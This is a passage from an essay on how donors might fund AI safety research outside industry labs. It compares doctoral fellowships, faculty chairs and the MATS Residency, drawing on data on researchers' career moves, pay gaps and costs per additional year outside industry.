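Between 2022 and 2024, the number of researchers going into industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of an academic brain drain. That may be too optimistic, because an academic job can be a two-year postdoc, after which the researcher joins a lab.

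The shift may also have been brief. The Computing Research Association's survey of university departments has figures for 2025, though they cover all computing doctorates. Among US graduates whose jobs were known, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Departments didn't know what had become of more than a quarter of their 2025 graduates. All these figures count frontier labs together with other employers such as banks and carmakers, so the share of doctorates going to labs must be much lower.

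Doctoral study can lead people to large companies because students publish papers that employers read. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. If a fellowship helped 100 students each get one more paper accepted, two to six more of them might join such firms. But female students and postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track post after a publication.

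A fellowship keeps someone out of industry only if they would otherwise have worked there. In the United States, many potential doctoral students go straight to companies. Hambrusch, Pollock and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing the Computing Research Workforce Shortfall*, report that the number of domestic students earning a bachelor's degree in computing each year grew by more than 65,000 between 2010 and 2023, while the number earning a doctorate grew by 433. Many students do a summer internship in their third year and accept a job before they have thought about graduate school. Hambrusch and colleagues propose a national fellowship that would reach students before that internship and then pay for their doctorates.

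Safety fellowships usually reach students who already plan a doctorate on AI safety. Such a student would probably have spent the next five years at a university even without the fellowship, although she might have had to work on something else.

### What became of the Buterin fellows

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays its Buterin doctoral fellows' tuition and fees for five years, plus a stipend of $40,000 a year in the US, UK or Canada. When the program began, it also offered $10,000 a year for research, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). FLI asks fellows to give away half their pay if they soon join certain AI companies, which raises the question of how many have joined one.

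It's too early to tell. Eight of the 15 technical fellows belong to the class of 2022, and FLI aimed that first round at people just starting their doctorates. Their five years of funding run until 2027, and the condition would then apply for two years, until 2029. FLI paused the program before the condition could affect most of its first fellows.

FLI gives a later job for only one of the 15 fellows, Zhijing Jin, who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. That is about the best result a donor could hope for, since she can supervise others. FLI lists 11 safety papers under her lab's name, and someone else is first author on ten of them. But one in 15 can't be treated as a success rate, since FLI may not have updated the other entries.

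Fellows can also do useful work long before they graduate. In 2023, three members of the class of 2022 (Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar) co-wrote a paper on the fundamental limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A donor who worries that a doctorate takes too long should therefore consider the student's research, which can start within a year, separately from the benefit of having a trained researcher at the end.

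The UK government pays for doctorates in groups, through training centers such as those in safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London and in the safety of autonomous systems at York. A center can train dozens of students, but only if there are enough professors to supervise them. FLI's postdoctoral fellowship is also limited by the supply of supervisors. Applicants must find a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to supporting their safety research, according to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*.

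### What a professor adds

In the median US computing program, each tenure-track professor accounts for about 0.45 doctorates a year (Computing Research Association). A safety professor who kept up that pace for 20 years would graduate nine students. If 61% went into industry, five or six would work there and three or four elsewhere. Some of the nine would have found another supervisor without the professorship, and some of those might have written theses on making models more capable.

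The best evidence that professors matter to students comes from Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), a study of AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI.

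Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* found that the effect was largest for doctoral students and for students who enrolled after the professor had left. That supports the explanation, because students who had already taken the professor's courses would have lost less. The paper measures the effect on startups, which a safety donor may not want more of. But if losing a professor means that later students know less about AI, fewer of them can probably do good safety research.

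Professors also advise courts, legislators and journalists. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as labs draw professors and students away, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

### How long would the professor stay?

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. By 2021, the top 1% of earners in industry made $1.94 million a year (in 2015 dollars), compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities. Donors could not sensibly close that gap for more than a few people.

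For most researchers the gap is much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men in AI research typically earned about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities. A donor could afford to cover the difference, but the industry figure averages pay across all kinds of employers, and Anthropic now offers at least $350,000 for alignment research.

The 68% also overstates how many researchers work for companies, because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry. They would count a professor who left Berkeley for METR or a government institute the same way as one who left for Google.

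Young researchers are the most likely to leave for industry. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations ten years into theirs. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it compares an unusually mobile group with a very settled one. Still, the promising assistant professors whom donors would most like to fund are the most likely to leave.

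Some come back, but about 70% of those who moved were still at companies five years later, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), which relays findings from what appears to be the same data. That means about 7% leave each year, slightly more than the 5% assumed earlier for fellows at labs. But the pull of industry may have grown since. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. In July 2026, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta.

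Even great academic success doesn't always keep researchers in universities. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced, minutes after winning the top prize in mathematics, that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

A donor can limit the damage from such departures by funding the post rather than the person. If the university holds the money for a chair in AI safety, the department can hire someone else when the first professor leaves, but if the money is a personal grant, the supervision it funds ends when she goes. Her students would need a new supervisor either way, and the search for a replacement can take a year or more.

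### Compute, publishing and second jobs

Professors also leave for research resources, which may matter more than pay to safety researchers. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, made clear that she needed the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research requires (爱范儿). Gonzalez says it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to research with graduate students on limited equipment.

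A fellowship that pays only for living costs and tuition doesn't solve this. A donor could add, say, $50,000 a year of compute for each student, but not access to unreleased models. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), which asked 53 experts which areas of AI reliability and security deserved funding, recommends subsidized access to frontier models along with programs to train people. Without such access, a university post is best suited to theory and work on public models.

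The freedom to publish helps universities compete with industry for researchers. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication can attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Akcigit and colleagues found that moving permanently from a university to industry raised researchers' earnings by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. A professor earning $100,000 might therefore make $163,000 at a company that forbade publication. If she valued publishing at 20% of the company salary, the offer would be worth about $130,000 to her, which closes about half of the pay gap.

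The argument is weaker against labs that let their safety staff publish, as Anthropic often does. But researchers in the Census data published 65% fewer papers a year on average after moving to industry, and Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. Some of those papers would have made AI more capable, so a safety donor needn't regret the loss of every one.

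Teaching is the main drawback of an academic job for someone who wants to do research. It's also how a professor reaches students who have never thought about AI safety, including the third-year undergraduates whom Hambrusch and colleagues want to reach before their internships. A donor could pay the university to halve a professor's teaching, but the professor would then reach fewer of these students.

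Joint appointments give professors both students and compute. They are probably becoming more common, because Census data show second jobs supplying a growing share of AI academics' income since about 2017. The true share is higher, as the data mostly leave out consulting fees. A professor who spends one day a week at Google DeepMind can run experiments there and still supervise a lab at her university. She also has a financial reason not to offend Google, which matters if donors funded her post so that somebody independent could criticize the frontier labs.

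Some joint schemes don't keep people out of industry, so a safety donor has no reason to pay for places on them. According to a press report that Parekh quotes in *AI*, Meta sometimes lets students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work in its AI research lab while they study for a doctorate at a local university. Two of the researchers who wrote the first paper on Llama, Meta's family of language models, came through that program.

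### The MATS Residency

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a new residency for experienced researchers, which falls between a postdoc and an ordinary research job. Residencies will last 6 to 24 months, and the first residents are due to start in early 2027. The program will take up to 30 people a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Residents will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and have no preset limit on compute. METR's pay range starts almost exactly where this one ends.

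MATS residents choose their own research and don't have to teach. MATS particularly wants people whose research program has no obvious home, according to its *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. The Anchor track is a two-year staff job for people who would rather not do a doctorate or postdoc, and the Incubation track is for people starting a new research agenda or organization. Residents in both tracks might otherwise have joined a lab because nobody else would employ them to do the research they wanted to do.

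The Bridge track, by contrast, is for people moving into AI safety, such as professors on sabbatical, and MATS also invites its own alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab." MATS mentions timing, geography and hiring cycles as typical obstacles for researchers who are ready for a safety job. An alumna waiting for a visa to work at Anthropic would do useful research in the meantime, but the residency wouldn't be keeping her out of industry, because donors would be paying her only until she could start there.

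MATS doesn't advertise any condition on where residents work afterwards, and residents will have access to advisors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The residency may therefore work like a doctorate, with residents spending one or two years outside the labs and then getting better offers from them.

MATS asks applicants what they would do if they didn't get a place. As with the fellowship, it could check those answers by following up with the people it turned down. If most of the strong applicants it rejected had gone to labs, that would be good evidence that the residency keeps people out of industry.

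### What a year outside industry costs

A doctorate on FLI's original terms costs about $80,000 a year, assuming tuition of $30,000, though tuition varies a lot between universities. A resident paid $220,000, the midpoint of MATS's range, costs about $275,000 if benefits and a desk add 25%. A professor paid $200,000 would cost $250,000 on the same assumption. None of these totals includes much compute.

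The relevant measure for a funded doctorate is the cost of each year that the recipient would otherwise have spent in industry. If a year of funding costs *c* and a share *p* of recipients would otherwise have been in industry, each additional year outside it costs *c*/*p*, which can make the doctorate less of a bargain than it looks.

| What the donor funds | Cost per year | Cost per additional year if *p* = 25% | Cost per additional year if *p* = 75% |
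|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | $80,000 | $320,000 | $107,000 |
| Faculty post | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |
| MATS Residency | $275,000 | $1,100,000 | $367,000 |

*p* is probably different for students and residents. Someone who has planned for years to do a doctorate on AI safety is less likely to join a company than an experienced engineer who already has an offer from a lab. If *p* is 25% for students and 75% for residents, each additional year costs $320,000 for a student and $367,000 for a resident. At those prices, most donors should prefer the resident, who can already run a project. If *p* is the same for both, a year of the resident's work would have to be worth about 3.4 years of a student's to justify the price. For the alumna waiting for her visa, *p* is close to zero, so no price per additional year would make sense.

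The table doesn't account for a professor's teaching and administration, which may take half her time, so $250,000 buys perhaps half a year of her own research. It also leaves out the research she makes possible for others. If a donor paid for her and two doctoral students, the total would be $410,000 for two and a half years of research, or $164,000 per year of research. That is far less than a resident costs, though students would do most of the work.

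Donors often endow chairs permanently. At a 4% annual payout, funding a chair at $250,000 a year requires an endowment of $6.25 million, which could instead pay for 78 years of doctoral study or almost 23 years of residencies. A donor who expects dangerous AI within ten years would expect most of that money to fund work that comes too late. That donor could offer a university $1.25 million to cover the first five years, on condition that the university pays the professor after that. Universities hire for the long term, so one that already wanted to expand in AI might well agree.

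A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2032. If timelines are short, she may never become the senior researcher the field lacks. A resident who starts in early 2027 could finish a two-year project by early 2029. A donor who expects to need the work by 2030 should therefore favor residencies, or doctoral students already halfway through who want to switch to safety.

The kind of research also matters. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of monitoring AI agents as important and likely to progress with $10 million over two years. A residency is long enough for that work. They rated eight other areas, including how to draw out a model's knowledge, as very important but unlikely to yield much on that budget and schedule. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programs lasting several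 years. The survey is small, with only three or four people rating some areas, but it suggests where long academic appointments would be most useful if there is still time for them.
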